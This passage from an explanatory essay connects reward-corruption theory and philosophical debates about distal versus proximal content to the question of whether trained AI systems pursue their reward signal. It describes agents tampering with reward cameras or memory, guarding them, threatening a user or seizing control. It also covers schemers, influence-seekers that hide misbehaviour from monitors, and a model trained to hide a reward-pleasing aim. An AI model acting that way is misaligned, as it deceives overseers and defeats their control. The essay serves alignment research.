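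Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved that reward data alone cannot settle this kind of question. They distinguish the true reward R(s) in a state s from the observed reward C_s(R(s)), where C_s is whatever corruption happens in that state. Suppose that in a second world the true reward is 1 − R(s) and the corruption maps x to C_s(1 − x). The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds and therefore behaves the same way. But its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step, so an agent that earns 80 points of true reward in 100 steps in one world earns 20 in the other.

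If the agent cannot rule out any reward function or any form of corruption, its worst-case loss, compared with an agent that knew the truth, is at least half that of the worst possible agent. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot that finds it gets the maximum reward when it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. From its rewards alone, the robot cannot tell whether the false reward is the one for standing in the shower or the one for baking cakes.

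Everitt and colleagues did not find the theorem surprising, since unlimited corruption leaves no connection between observed and true reward. The theorem is useful because it shows that designers have to supply an assumption about corruption. For example, designers might guarantee that no corruption occurs while the robot is back in the laboratory, and limit how many other states can be corrupt. Even under such assumptions, Everitt and colleagues showed that agents that reason carefully about possible corruption can do almost as badly as possible.

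The theorem supports the camera no more than it supports the box. The agent in Cohen's argument settles on the camera because it tries to maximise the reward it receives, without considering whether that reward might be corrupt. In the interview, Cohen described reward as simply an observation that the algorithm treats as evidence about its goal. An agent could treat a reading as evidence and still discount it after tampering with the camera, but only if its designers had somehow told it which readings to discount. Whether training produces agents that pursue reward is a separate dispute.

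### Chess and the complexity of the world

Cohen gives an exception to his premise about initial bias. For a program that has only played chess, "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler model than one in which a computer on Earth runs the program and issues rewards after checking a simulated board. The difference is so large that a rational agent would never spend time on the second model. The agent would also struggle to test that model, since it could affect the outside world only by sending messages to spectators through its pawn moves.

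The exception applies less as an agent's work involves more of the real world. An agent that manages a company's computers needs a detailed model of computers and cameras anyway, so the hypothesis that its reward depends on a camera requires little extra modelling. *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay by Cohen, predicts that developers will probably build advanced agents on top of world models already trained on a great deal of data. Developers now build agents this way from language models trained on plenty of text about cameras, computers and reward.

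The essay also argues that an agent that dismissed the proximal model without evidence would probably dismiss many other reasonable hypotheses, making it less capable. This argument is weaker than the one about world models, because designers might give an agent one strong bias about its reward and leave it open-minded about everything else. The history of human dogmatism does not rule this out. Cohen estimated a 25% chance that the premise fails for at least 35% of very advanced agents, and a 3% chance that it fails for at least 90% of them. These estimates are deliberately optimistic and concern agents whose developers are not trying to avoid the argument.

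Designers can also build in such a bias on purpose. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent that works in a sealed room with a human operator, who types in its rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent cares only about rewards within the current episode. This setup leaves one loophole, because the agent might think its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, and might trick the operator into going outside and starting a process that later alters the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, a model based on the stored number is as accurate as one based on the number the operator gives.

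Cohen and colleagues close the loophole with a prior that penalises memory use. A model that uses ℓ cells of working memory during an episode has a prior weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is one half, a model that uses 20 more cells than another starts with about a millionth of the other's weight. Keeping track of the outside world during an episode takes extra memory, so the penalty favours models in which events outside the room don't affect the current rewards.

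They proved that, as β approaches zero, the probability that the agent eventually settles on such models for good approaches one. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the true model does. Their only support for this assumption is a loose analogy with successful game-playing programs on a public leaderboard, where those for larger environments used more memory. The agent also needs far more computation than any real computer could provide.

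This prior keeps the agent's ambitions inside the room but does not make it care about what the operator wants. A model in which reward comes from a memory cell is acceptable as long as the causal path to that cell does not pass through the outside world. Cohen and colleagues accept that the agent would have reason to give convincing answers, and would give correct ones only to the extent that the operator could tell whether they were correct.

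### Marking the tampered cases

One of the podcast's hosts suggested an easier way to create the bias. During training, people could hold a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times and tell the agent that those rewards do not count.

Cohen replied by asking how they would tell it. Suppose they press a second button that cancels the reward. The distal model stays as it was, and the proximal model becomes "the reward is the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the second button". This revised model fits all the new data. If the agent later holds a number on a sheet of paper up to the camera when nobody is at the second button, the reward matches the number on the paper, as the revised model predicts.

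The extra clause does make the proximal model more complicated. If describing the second button takes 20 bits, a prior that halves a model's weight for each bit shifts the odds by a factor of about a million towards the box. One test as decisive as the sheet of paper in the earlier calculation would shift them back. Cohen thought designers might be able to add enough complications to keep an agent from ever considering the proximal model, and he wanted people to study the idea, but it would have to work before the agent ran its first test.

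### The price of an experiment

An agent will test the models only if it expects to gain from knowing the answer. Let p be its probability for the proximal model, g the extra reward per step it could get by controlling the camera, N the number of future steps it cares about, and c the reward it gives up to run the test. Leaving aside the cost of taking control, a decisive test is worthwhile if

p × g × N > c.

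With odds of 1,000 to 1 for the box, p is about 0.001. If honest work brings an average reward of 0.6 and control of the camera would bring 1, then g is 0.4. A test that loses the agent one point of reward is worthwhile if the agent plans over more than roughly 2,500 future steps. An agent that plans over only the next five would not run the test. This is why Cohen regards short-sighted agents as one of the better ways to avoid the argument's conclusion, although many developers will want agents that plan far ahead.

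If people might catch the agent and switch it off, it stands to lose all its future honest reward. On the same figures, it should then run the test only if the chance of being switched off is below about 1 in 1,500. So close supervision can deter an agent from experimenting even if it cares about the distant future. Cohen replies that a brilliant agent can usually find an experiment that gives up little expected reward, and that anyone who says none exists has to show it for the particular setting. In his essay, he estimated a 30% chance that this premise fails for at least 30% of very advanced agents, again choosing a deliberately optimistic figure.

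The agent may not need to experiment. If a reflection on the box makes a 3 look like an 8 to the camera, the reward will match the camera's reading. Like the banana peel, this is evidence for the nearer link, and the agent will have it without having done anything suspicious. Such an accident is likely if the agent runs for long enough.

Designers can make the test impossible by no longer showing the agent its rewards. Cohen's *AI X-risk* essay considers an agent that knows it will never see another reward but still tries to earn as much as it can. No future observation can distinguish the two models, so the agent should act on a weighted average of them. In the box example, it would put a sheet of paper showing a 1 in front of the camera, guard it carefully, and also work hard to raise the number on the box. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so neither aim completely outweighs the other. People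 might benefit if the agent could guard the camera without using up what they need. But the agent could no longer learn from reward, and Cohen expects most developers to want agents that keep learning.

### Links nearer than the camera

Software reads the digits in the camera's image, and the result travels along a wire to a memory cell, where it is stored before reaching the agent. The reasoning that favours the camera over the box also favours the memory cell over the camera. If the agent writes a 1 into the cell while the camera's image shows 0.4, it registers a reward of 1.

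The podcast's other host said that changing a line of its own code must be easier for an agent than taking over the world, and asked Cohen why it would not do that and stop. Cohen answered that it would have to do both. An agent that had only altered the memory cell would expect people to notice and shut it down the next day, after which the cell would be useless to it. It would therefore still need to protect the computer, just as an agent fixed on the camera would need to protect the camera.

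The answer explains why the agent would remain dangerous, but it leaves open where the agent's beliefs would settle. That probably depends on how risky each further test is. Holding up a sheet of paper is safe, but an agent that experiments on its own memory might damage its ability to act. Cohen accepted a comparison with a person performing brain surgery on himself. An agent that already expects near-perfect reward from controlling the camera has little to gain by taking such a risk. It may therefore settle on a link that is not the nearest to the machine but is still far from the box.

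Under any of these models, the agent would have no reason to make some changes inside the machine. The host asked whether the agent might erase its memory of every step on which it had received a reward below 1. Cohen replied that no model consistent with the agent's past experience predicts more reward from forgetting.

### Learning from actions instead of rewards

The argument also applies to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches what people do, infers the goal behind it and then pursues that goal, rather than receiving a number from a camera. On Hear This Idea, Cohen described the two models for this case. In the distal model, people choose their actions because the actions do them good, whereas in the proximal model they choose them because the actions cause a record of human-like behaviour to enter the machine. Every recorded action has had that effect, so the record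 supports both models. Cohen thought an agent might be somewhat more likely to dismiss the proximal model here, because it is a strange explanation of why people act.

A system that only predicts what a person would do, and then does it, has no goal whose source it needs to identify. Cohen hopes developers will stay with such systems. Several writers have argued that very advanced imitators would still be dangerous. Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six of these arguments in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* and explain why they think each is mistaken. But developers of language models usually start with an imitator and then train it further with rewards. Cohen's essay points out that this extra training can create the incentive the imitator lacked, unless something keeps the system close to what a person would have done.

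## The same problem for beliefs in the philosophy of mind

Cohen took the words "proximal" and "distal" from a debate about beliefs. When a woman sees a dog and comes to believe that a dog is there, light from the dog produces a pattern of activity in her retina, and that pattern produces the belief. Many philosophers think that a belief gets its content, the thing it is about, at least partly from its causes. They have to explain why her belief is about the dog and not the retinal pattern, which is a nearer cause. This is the distality problem, which Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, trace back to David Armstrong's work of 1968 and Fred Dretske's of 1981.

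A related difficulty, the disjunction problem, is that the simplest causal theory of belief makes error impossible. Suppose the woman sometimes mistakes a distant fox for a dog. If a belief is about whatever causes it, hers is about "a dog or a distant fox", so it is true even when she sees a fox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. On the simplest causal theory, the paper is part of what the belief is about because it caused the belief, so this belief is true as well.

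The disjunction problem is about different things that can start the chain, as when the learner in the strawberry case mistakenly counts wax strawberries as strawberries. The distality problem is about successive links in one chain, as when the learner wrongly targets the button press.

### Theories that use only probabilities

Roche and Sober examine theories that work out a belief's content from a list of its possible causes and the probabilities that connect them to it. They write the chain as

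C_d → X → C_p → B.

Here X is the dog's presence, C_d is something earlier that brought the dog there, C_p is the retinal state, and B is the occurrence of the belief. Each link raises the probability of the later links and screens off the earlier links from the later ones, as the button press screened off the strawberry from the label.

A theory passes their distality test if it gives X as the content, rather than C_d or C_p, under at least one set of probabilities that meets these conditions. It passes their disjunction test if it can give "dog" rather than "fox" or "dog or fox" when the two animals never appear together and each sometimes accompanies the belief. One contrived set of probabilities is enough to pass, so passing is only weak support for a theory. A theory fails only if no allowed set of probabilities gives the right answer.

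They consider eight basic theories, two of which are equivalent and share a row below.

| The belief is about the cause that... | Passes the disjunction test | Passes the distality test |
|---|---|---|
| is certain, given the belief | No | No |
| makes the belief certain | Yes | No |
| raises the belief's probability, or has its own raised by the belief | Yes | No |
| is most probable, given the belief | No | Yes |
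| makes the belief most probable | Yes | No |
| gains the most probability from the belief | Yes | No |
| adds the most probability to the belief | Yes | No |

An invented example shows why no row has two passes. Suppose the woman looks out of her window on 500 occasions. A dog is outside on 300 of them, a distant fox on 100, and neither on the other 100. A particular retinal state occurs on 150 of the dog occasions and 10 of the fox occasions. When it occurs, she forms the belief nine times out of ten. When it does not, she forms the belief one time in five, whatever is outside. She forms the belief 212 times in total.

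| Possible content | Occasions | Occasions with the belief | Probability of the belief, given this | Probability of this, given the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | 300 | 165 | 55% | 78% |
| A distant fox | 100 | 27 | 27% | 13% |
| A dog or a distant fox | 400 | 192 | 48% | 91% |
| The retinal state | 160 | 144 | 90% | 68% |

If the belief is about whatever makes it most probable, it is about the retinal state. As with the strawberry and the button press, different numbers would not change this, because the belief's 55% probability given a dog is an average of its probabilities with the retinal state (90%) and without it (20%). The same kind of averaging also correctly makes the belief about a dog rather than "a dog or a distant fox", because the 48% for that combination lies between the figures for the two animals.

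If the belief is instead about whatever is most probable given the belief, the dog is a better candidate than the retinal state, because she sometimes forms the belief when a dog is there but this retinal state is absent. But "a dog or a distant fox" is a better candidate than the dog, since a dog can never be more probable than a dog or something else.

Roche and Sober also combine the basic theories into 240 hybrids. Half require a cause to meet every condition in a set of two or more, and the other half require it to meet at least one. None of the hybrids passes both tests. For example, "a dog or a distant fox" has the highest figure in the table's last column and the retinal state has the highest in the column before it, so no cause satisfies a theory that requires the highest figure in both. The hybrids are somewhat less varied than the number 240 suggests, though this doesn't affect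 the proofs. The theories in the fifth and last rows of the first table always rank causes in the same order, because the measure Roche and Sober use for the last one only subtracts the belief's overall probability from each figure.

They consider three responses and find some promise in one, which is to measure differently how strongly a belief supports a possible cause. Their example is

Pr(X | B)² − Pr(X)².

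With one set of probabilities, this formula scores the dog at 0.393, the retinal state at 0.377 and the earlier cause at 0.277. With another, it scores "dog" above "dog or fox", so it passes both tests. But Roche and Sober admit that they have no reason for squaring the probabilities rather than cubing them. They also show that the formula fails a stricter disjunction test, in which foxes as well as dogs make the belief more likely, as one would expect if both can cause it. In the example of the woman at the window, it scores the retinal state at 0.36 and the dog at only 0.25. The formula shows that their proofs do not rule out every probabilistic theory, but it gives little reason to expect a good one.

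### Learning and biological function

In *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Artiga and Sebastián argue that the content of a mental state should not depend on how often different things cause it. They describe a predator that avoids bees and also avoids droneflies, which are harmless but look like bees. Suppose each kind of insect triggers the predator's avoidance state 60% of the time, and droneflies outnumber bees by 60 to 40. Droneflies then cause the state more often than bees do. Yet the predator's caution makes sense only if the state is about bees, and it would be odd if someone could change what the state is about by killing some bees.

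In Dretske's 1981 theory, a belief about dogs gets its content during a learning period, when it occurs only if a dog is present. If a fox triggers the belief later, the belief is false. This solves the problem of foxes as long as none appear during the learning period, but the belief could still be about the image on the retina instead of the dog. Roche and Sober prove that if the belief always occurs with a dog, it also always occurs with the nearer link in the causal chain. AI designers who remove every fake from their training data face the same problem.

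By 1986, Dretske had turned to biological function. Theories based on biological function, known as teleosemantics, usually define a part's function as whatever natural selection favoured it for doing. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood, and a brain state can likewise have the function of indicating dogs even when a fox sets it off.

Function alone still does not settle which link in the causal chain is represented, as Dretske saw from the case of certain ocean bacteria. These bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down towards oxygen-free sediment, where they thrive. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them upwards to their deaths. If the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, the bacteria have made an error, but if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, the magnets are working perfectly. Natural selection favoured both kinds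 of tracking together, because the bacteria track the sediment by tracking the field.

Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* describes a rule the philosopher Karen Neander proposed for deciding whether a toad's perception is about a worm or about the pattern the worm makes on its retina. The pattern carries information about the worm, but the worm carries no information about the pattern, so the rule selects the worm. Peter Schulte, another philosopher, objected that the rule can select something too far back in the causal chain. Suppose some insects turned red after eating potassium, and toads evolved to catch red insects because they needed potassium. The redness would carry information about the potassium, so the rule would make the toad's perception about a hidden nutrient rather than anything the toad can see. An AI that takes its labels to mean "things that come from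 strawberry farms" goes too far back in a similar way.

Dretske's own remedy relies on animals that can detect the same thing in several ways. Garson gives the example of a kangaroo rat that recognises rattlesnakes by sight or by sound. Either one sets off the same internal state, and the snake is their common cause. A sceptic could say that the state is about "a snakelike sight or a snakelike sound", so Dretske also required that the animal be able to learn new signs. If the rat later learns the snake's smell, the sceptic's list is incomplete, and no fixed list of signs can specify what the state is about.

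Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, when the list is complete. Garson's version of the argument seems to avoid this, because he argues that the rat's brain never has the function of responding to a particular list, only to whatever signs its learning adds. The remedy also seems to deny definite content to senses that work from birth without learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Dretske later stopped requiring learning for a state to have any content.

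### Perceptual constancy

Schulte's 2018 solution doesn't depend on learning. He relies on perceptual constancy, the ability to perceive a stable feature of an object while the input to the senses changes. A toad's visual system responds in the same way to an object 1 cm high whether its image covers 2° of the retina or 32°. The object is present every time but no single retinal pattern is, so Schulte concludes that the system has the function of responding to the object. He adds two rules for choosing among the remaining candidates. The content should be the least disjunctive cause, which excludes long lists of retinal patterns, and if several causes tie, it should be the nearest of them, which excludes the potassium.

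Garson thinks Schulte's proposal is a narrower version of Dretske's idea. Constancy mechanisms and combinations of sight and sound both turn many inputs into one internal state, but Schulte gives no separate argument for requiring constancy. Garson also finds the rule against disjunctive causes ad hoc, since it excludes the unwanted answer without explaining why that answer is wrong. He acknowledges that the first objection carries less weight if Schulte wants to explain only perception within a single sense.

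Balthazar makes a more damaging objection in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*. He finds something at the proximal end of the chain that also stays constant. In his example, two surfaces fill a viewer's field of vision. The white one reflects all the light that falls on it, and the grey one reflects half.

| Light on the white surface | Light on the grey surface | Light reaching the eye from each | Surface that looks white |
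|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 and 3 | White |
| 3 | 3 | 3 and 1.5 | White |
| 3 | 9 | 3 and 4.5 | Grey |

A simple constancy mechanism treats the brightest region as white, so the white surface still looks white when the light dims evenly. In both of the first two cases, the white surface is present and the incoming light is brightest in that place. By Schulte's test, the perception could be about either the surface or this property of the light. In the last row, one is present without the other, and the perception depends on the light.

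Schulte could reply that whiteness is a more natural property than a relation between regions of light. Balthazar answers that whatever makes a surface reflect light as it does is also relational. For example, an electron absorbs light only if the light's energy matches the gap between the electron's present energy level and a vacant one. Reflectance also seems disjunctive rather than a single property, because many different physical structures produce it.

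Real vision is far more complicated than this mechanism, but Balthazar argues that the leading models of colour constancy also rely on some feature of the incoming light. Any mechanism that computes its output from its inputs must respond to some property of those inputs. In realistic cases, that property may be so complicated that "a white surface" is a much simpler description. Schulte's preference for natural causes would then have some force, but he would still need to justify it.

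### Davidson, Quine and the shared cause

Donald Davidson and W. V. Quine disagreed about the same choice for language. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language by watching what its speakers say and when. A speaker agrees to "Gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. Quine held that the linguist should match "Gavagai" to the stimulation of the speaker's senses rather than to the rabbit, because a counterfeit rabbit could produce the same stimulation. But Vilardo (2022), in *Between the Proximal and the Distal*, finds other passages in *Word and Object* that tie meaning to circumstances everyone can observe. Davidson called the two accounts the proximal and distal theories of meaning, and he urged Quine to adopt the distal one.

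Part of Davidson's case was that two people can see the same rabbit but cannot share nerve endings. If meaning lies in the stimulation of nerve endings, it is hard to say what it would take for two people to mean the same thing. Quine himself had recognised this difficulty in 1965.

In *Davidson's Criticism of the Proximal Theory of Meaning*, Greimann (2005) discusses a second argument, in which Davidson imagines a man whose senses react to a warthog exactly as other people's react to a rabbit. On the proximal theory, his "Gavagai" means "rabbit", so he is wrong every time he says it of a warthog. But he has no way to notice this, and other people might be in the same position. On the distal theory, his word means "warthog".

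Greimann replies that, on the proximal theory, the man is not wrong, because the stimulation that gives his sentence its meaning also makes it true. Greimann thinks this is just as bad, since the truth of "Snow is white" would then depend on the speaker and not on snow.

Quine eventually took a position between the two. He still located stimulation at the nerve endings, but argued that natural selection has given people similar standards for which experiences resemble each other. Two people can therefore agree about a rabbit even though their nerves react differently.

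Bergström points out in *Davidson's objections to Quine's empiricism* that the distal theory has trouble with mistakes. A man who looks through a window at someone watering the lawn and says "It's raining" is mistaken, but the meaning of "raining" has not changed. Davidson can handle this case by tying a word's meaning to what usually causes people to use it. A harder case is a man who from now on wears spectacles that make green things look red. The distal theory seems to imply that he now means green by "red", but it is more natural to say that he is wrong about colours.

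Bergström also notes that the causes of a belief go back further than the rabbit, so Davidson needs a reason to stop there. Davidson answers that speakers and their interpreters find the rabbit salient. That works among people, who notice much the same things, but an AI might find a different cause salient.

### From beliefs to goals

The arithmetic applies to goals as well as beliefs, because B could be a positive label or a high reward instead of a belief. However, Roche and Sober limited their conclusions to perceptual beliefs, and their theories leave out a preference for simple explanations, which a learning system can also use.

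The solutions are harder to apply to AI. Philosophers start from the fact that people have beliefs about dogs, and they reject any theory that denies it. AI designers cannot assume that a trained system has a goal about apricots, because they are still trying to give it one. On a theory based on function, the system's goal might be about apricots because its trainers selected it for delivering them, and delivering wax ones would be an error. This description could be right, but the system would still deliver wax apricots. Similarly, toads snap at a strip of cardboard that moves like a worm, whatever philosophers say the toads' perception is about.

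Greimann's reply to Davidson is also relevant to a machine whose goal is about its camera image. The machine makes no mistake by the standard of that goal when it puts a photograph in front of the lens, so showing it the difference between the photograph and an apricot would give it no reason to stop.

A belief about the wrong link also doesn't change the rest of the chain. If the woman at the window had beliefs only about her retina, dogs would come and go as before, and the percentages in the table would still hold. But an agent that wanted the retinal state could produce it with a picture of a dog, and that state would then no longer be evidence of a dog.

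An agent acting on a goal can even exploit the philosophers' remedies to cheat. In Dretske's scheme, either the sight or the sound of the snake is enough to set off the internal state, so an agent that wanted to be in that state would need to fake only the easier of the two. In Balthazar's example, a machine is supposed to paint a grey surface white, but its goal is about the brightest region in its camera image, so it could achieve that goal by pointing a lamp at the surface.

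## Whether trained systems come to pursue the reward signal

Cohen's argument about the box and the camera concerns an agent that already tries to maximise its reward. Developers do not write that aim into language models. They use reward to strengthen some behaviours over others, and researchers disagree about how often this produces a system that pursues the reward.

### Reward as a cause of learning

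In his well-known 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reward shapes a system during training but need not become its goal. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, repeats Turner's example of an AI with a simple rule that triggers a grabbing routine if something that looks like trash appears near the centre of its view. Rewarding the AI for collecting trash would strengthen this rule, although reward is not part of the rule.

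Similarly, the woman's button presses could make the apricot machine very good at fetching apricots even if it never formed a concept of the button or the stored number. *Physics of RL*, an essay that models reinforcement learning mathematically, describes an extreme case, a system that memorises a good action for every training situation. Such a system could score as well in training as one that planned to get reward.

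Training can also produce a goal that lies outside the feedback chain. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. If it had pursued reward and understood where reward came from, it would have gone for the coin.

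A high score in training is therefore poor evidence that a system's goal is the score. But the agent in the coin game had no understanding of its own training, whereas several recent language models reason, without special prompting, about which answers their grader (usually a program or another model) will score highly.

### Upstream and downstream of the reward

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, distinguishes two possible outcomes in *Reward function design: a starter pack* (December 2025). A system that generalises upstream comes to want whatever causes the reward, which for the apricot machine includes the apricot, the woman's approval and the button press. A system that generalises downstream comes to want the reward itself and its effects, which include the stored number and the changes that the number makes to the machine's program.

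An upstream goal can still be dangerous. A commenter on *Physics of RL* imagines someone who wants to be healthier and rewards a powerful agent according to his heart rate, hours of sleep and daily steps. The agent might suggest exercise routines and encourage him, as he intended. If it pursued the three measurements, which are upstream of the reward, it might threaten to kill him unless he exercised. If it pursued the reward, it might set its own reward as high as possible and kill anyone who could interfere.

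The commenter also distinguished an agent's target from its ability to plan. An agent without foresight might tamper with its reward by accident and receive more reward, which would train it to tamper more often. Turner's objection does not rule this out. He warns against assuming that the agent wanted reward beforehand, but an agent can learn to tamper in the same way that it learns to grab trash.

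### How selection can favour reasoning about reward

The main reply to Turner is that training works somewhat like natural selection. Ways of thinking that accompany high reward become more common, and thinking about how to get reward can be one of them.

For example, suppose a model attempts a coding task 100 times. In 20 attempts it reasons about the grader and works out what it checks, and 15 of these succeed. Of the other 80, 40 succeed. If training makes the model imitate its successful attempts, the share of attempts with reasoning about the grader rises from 20% to 27% (15 out of 55), even if nobody deliberately rewards that reasoning.

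Biologists describe such changes with the Price equation. In its standard form, the change in the average level of a trait z is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄,

where w is success and w̄ is average success. The first term measures selection, which depends on how the trait and success vary together. The other term, called transmission, covers changes in the trait as it passes from one generation to the next. In the coding example, the selection term is 0.04/0.55, or about 7 percentage points, which accounts for the whole rise.

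*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to a language model learning to solve school mathematics problems. The researchers measured features of the model's internal activity at its twelfth layer and trained only the later layers. The same text therefore always produced the same feature scores, which removed the transmission term and left selection as the only possible cause of change. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction of its later change, although the size and course of that change varied. This result supports the general mechanism but does not establish how often reasoning about reward is the trait that benefits.

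Teun van der Weij and colleagues aimed to measure these pressures more generally in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, gives a quantitative account of why a trait becomes more common during reinforcement learning, and they checked it on several training set-ups. They hope it will let researchers test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. Researchers still have to decide what counts as the trait. If they count every attempt that mentions the grader, they will learn why such attempts become more common, but not whether the model is pursuing a good verdict or a large number.

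### Links beyond the reward

The same argument applies to links that come after the reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from an AI safety organisation, follows the causes that let a motivation survive training and influence what the AI does in use. In simplified form, the chain is

action → reward → return → influence in deployment → consequences of that influence.

Return is the quantity that basic reinforcement learning uses to decide how much to strengthen a particular action. It adds up the rewards from that action onwards and gives later rewards less weight:

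Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.5, an action that gains 1 point now but loses 1.5 points on the next step has a return of 0.25, so training strengthens it even though it lowers the total reward by 0.5. Return screens off reward as the button press screened off the strawberry, so selection favours a system that pursues return whenever the two differ.

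Redwood Research calls a system a fitness-seeker if it pursues influence in deployment or something shortly before it in the chain. The essay compares such systems with others that could do equally well in training:

| Type of system | What it pursues |
|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | Reward on the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward |
| Return-seeker | Return on the current action |
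| Influence-seeker | Continued influence on the AI's behaviour, even at the cost of reward |
| Schemer | Something it can achieve by having influence in deployment |
| Mixture of habits | Many separate aims that together earn high reward |

Language models usually receive one reward at the end of an episode. Every action then has the same return as the whole episode, so a reward-seeker and a return-seeker behave identically, and there is no reason from training to expect one over the other. Redwood Research suggests that developers could deliberately produce return-seekers with the short-sighted training that Farquhar and colleagues used in Camera Dropbox. A system that cares about only one action at a time would be less able to take control of anything.

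The essay's argument for expecting fitness-seekers rests on simplicity. A single aim that applies everywhere gets reinforced in more situations than a habit suited to one task. A schemer also has a single aim, but it needs an extra step of reasoning to conclude that high reward will serve that aim. If that step never changes the schemer's behaviour in training, it may disappear. This is a reasonable conjecture about how networks learn, but the essay does not claim that fitness-seekers are certain to arise. It mentions that a training method called inoculation prompting can let well-intentioned systems score nearly as well as fitness-seekers.

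The essay uses "upstream" and "downstream" relative to influence in deployment, so reward is upstream in its terms. Starting from influence reveals a problem for developers: if they detect reward-seekers and train against them, they may select for systems that will give up reward to survive the process.

The exact target also affects what people can safely ask a system to do. For example, developers might use a model to monitor another copy of itself. A reward-seeker would probably report misbehaviour if it expected a reward for doing so, but an influence-seeker might keep quiet because a report could lead people to withdraw the model.

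### Why varied training may matter

A model with only one task can learn a trick for it, but with thousands of tasks it may do better to work out what each grader rewards. *Physics of RL* expresses this idea in equations. It classifies each attempt as reward-seeking or not, and tracks how often the model uses each approach, how well each one works, and how much learning carries over between training environments.

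In a single environment, reward-seeking can dominate if it starts with a large enough advantage and the model is slow to learn a direct method. It can also dominate without an initial advantage if the model improves at it quickly enough. Otherwise, the model mostly practices the direct method, which catches up before reward-seeking becomes common.

Some arithmetic much simpler than the essay's equations shows how variety can change the result. In the coding example, attempts that considered the grader succeeded 75% of the time and the others 50%, so one round of training multiplied the odds of considering the grader by 1.5. Suppose this continues for ten rounds, after which the direct method works just as well and selection stops. Suppose also that every other environment adds a tenth as much to the growth in reward-seeking, while direct methods do not carry over at all. After ten rounds,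 the share of attempts that consider the grader is:

| Share at the start | 1 environment | 10 environments | 20 environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 69% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 18% | 93% |

The essay reports a similar trade-off in its own model. Even if reward-seeking starts out very rare, it can become dominant if training is varied enough. The boundary between the cases where it becomes dominant and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when the starting probability and the number of environments are both on logarithmic scales. So for each tenfold fall in the starting probability, the number of environments needed for reward-seeking to dominate grows by roughly the same factor each time.

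Whether trained systems come to pursue the reward signal depends on whether reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as direct skills do. One commenter thought that drives suited to a particular context might make the best strategies easier to learn. Another wanted the essay's model to include how hard each skill is to learn, and pointed out that arithmetic also carries over widely but isn't a form of reward-seeking. The essay warns against taking the details seriously and proposes testing the idea on small models in which researchers can measure each quantity.

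### A model trained to please its grader

Researchers can also deliberately create a reward-seeking model and check how far the behaviour spreads. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) did this with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. The study focused on reward models, AI systems that learn to imitate human judgements and then supply the rewards in training.

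The team invented 52 faults that reward models might have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate, or lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. The team trained the model on fake articles, memos and research abstracts that described all 52 as real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them, using examples and a simulated reward model, and kept the other five out of this stage.

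Reading the documents made little difference to how often the model exploited either group. During the later training, it exploited the 47 much more often, but it also increasingly exploited the five for which it had received no reward. In another test, the team showed it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models give higher scores to answers with unnecessary code blocks. When the team asked about a different article, on solar panels, the model put part of its answer in a code block.

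These tests distinguish the model from Turner's trash-collecting AI. A model that had learned only rewarded habits would not start using code blocks after reading that a reward model rated them highly. Marks and colleagues concluded that their model had learned a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would rate highly.

The researchers designed the training to produce this aim, however, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary training does. It shows that a model can combine a fact from one document with a tendency from later training and act on a reward it has never received. The researchers also trained the model to hide its aim. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong, and the three with access to the model and its training data discovered the aim.

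### What versions of o3 pursued

Højmark and colleagues looked for the same tendency in a model that nobody had trained to have it. OpenAI supplied four saved versions of its o3 model from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training.

The researchers did not simply put the grader's preferences in the prompt, because the model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. Instead, they trained copies of each version on synthetic documents that presented false claims as fact. As in the list-comprehension example, one copy learned that the grader and another party wanted opposite things, and a second copy learned the same preferences the other way round. For a feature f of the code, the measure was

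grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the other party prefers f.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes 36 specially trained copies of each version of o3, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of four parties (the grader, the user, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law). A model that ignored both parties would have a gap near zero, and one that always followed the grader would have a gap of 100 percentage points. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew as the original training progressed. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little.

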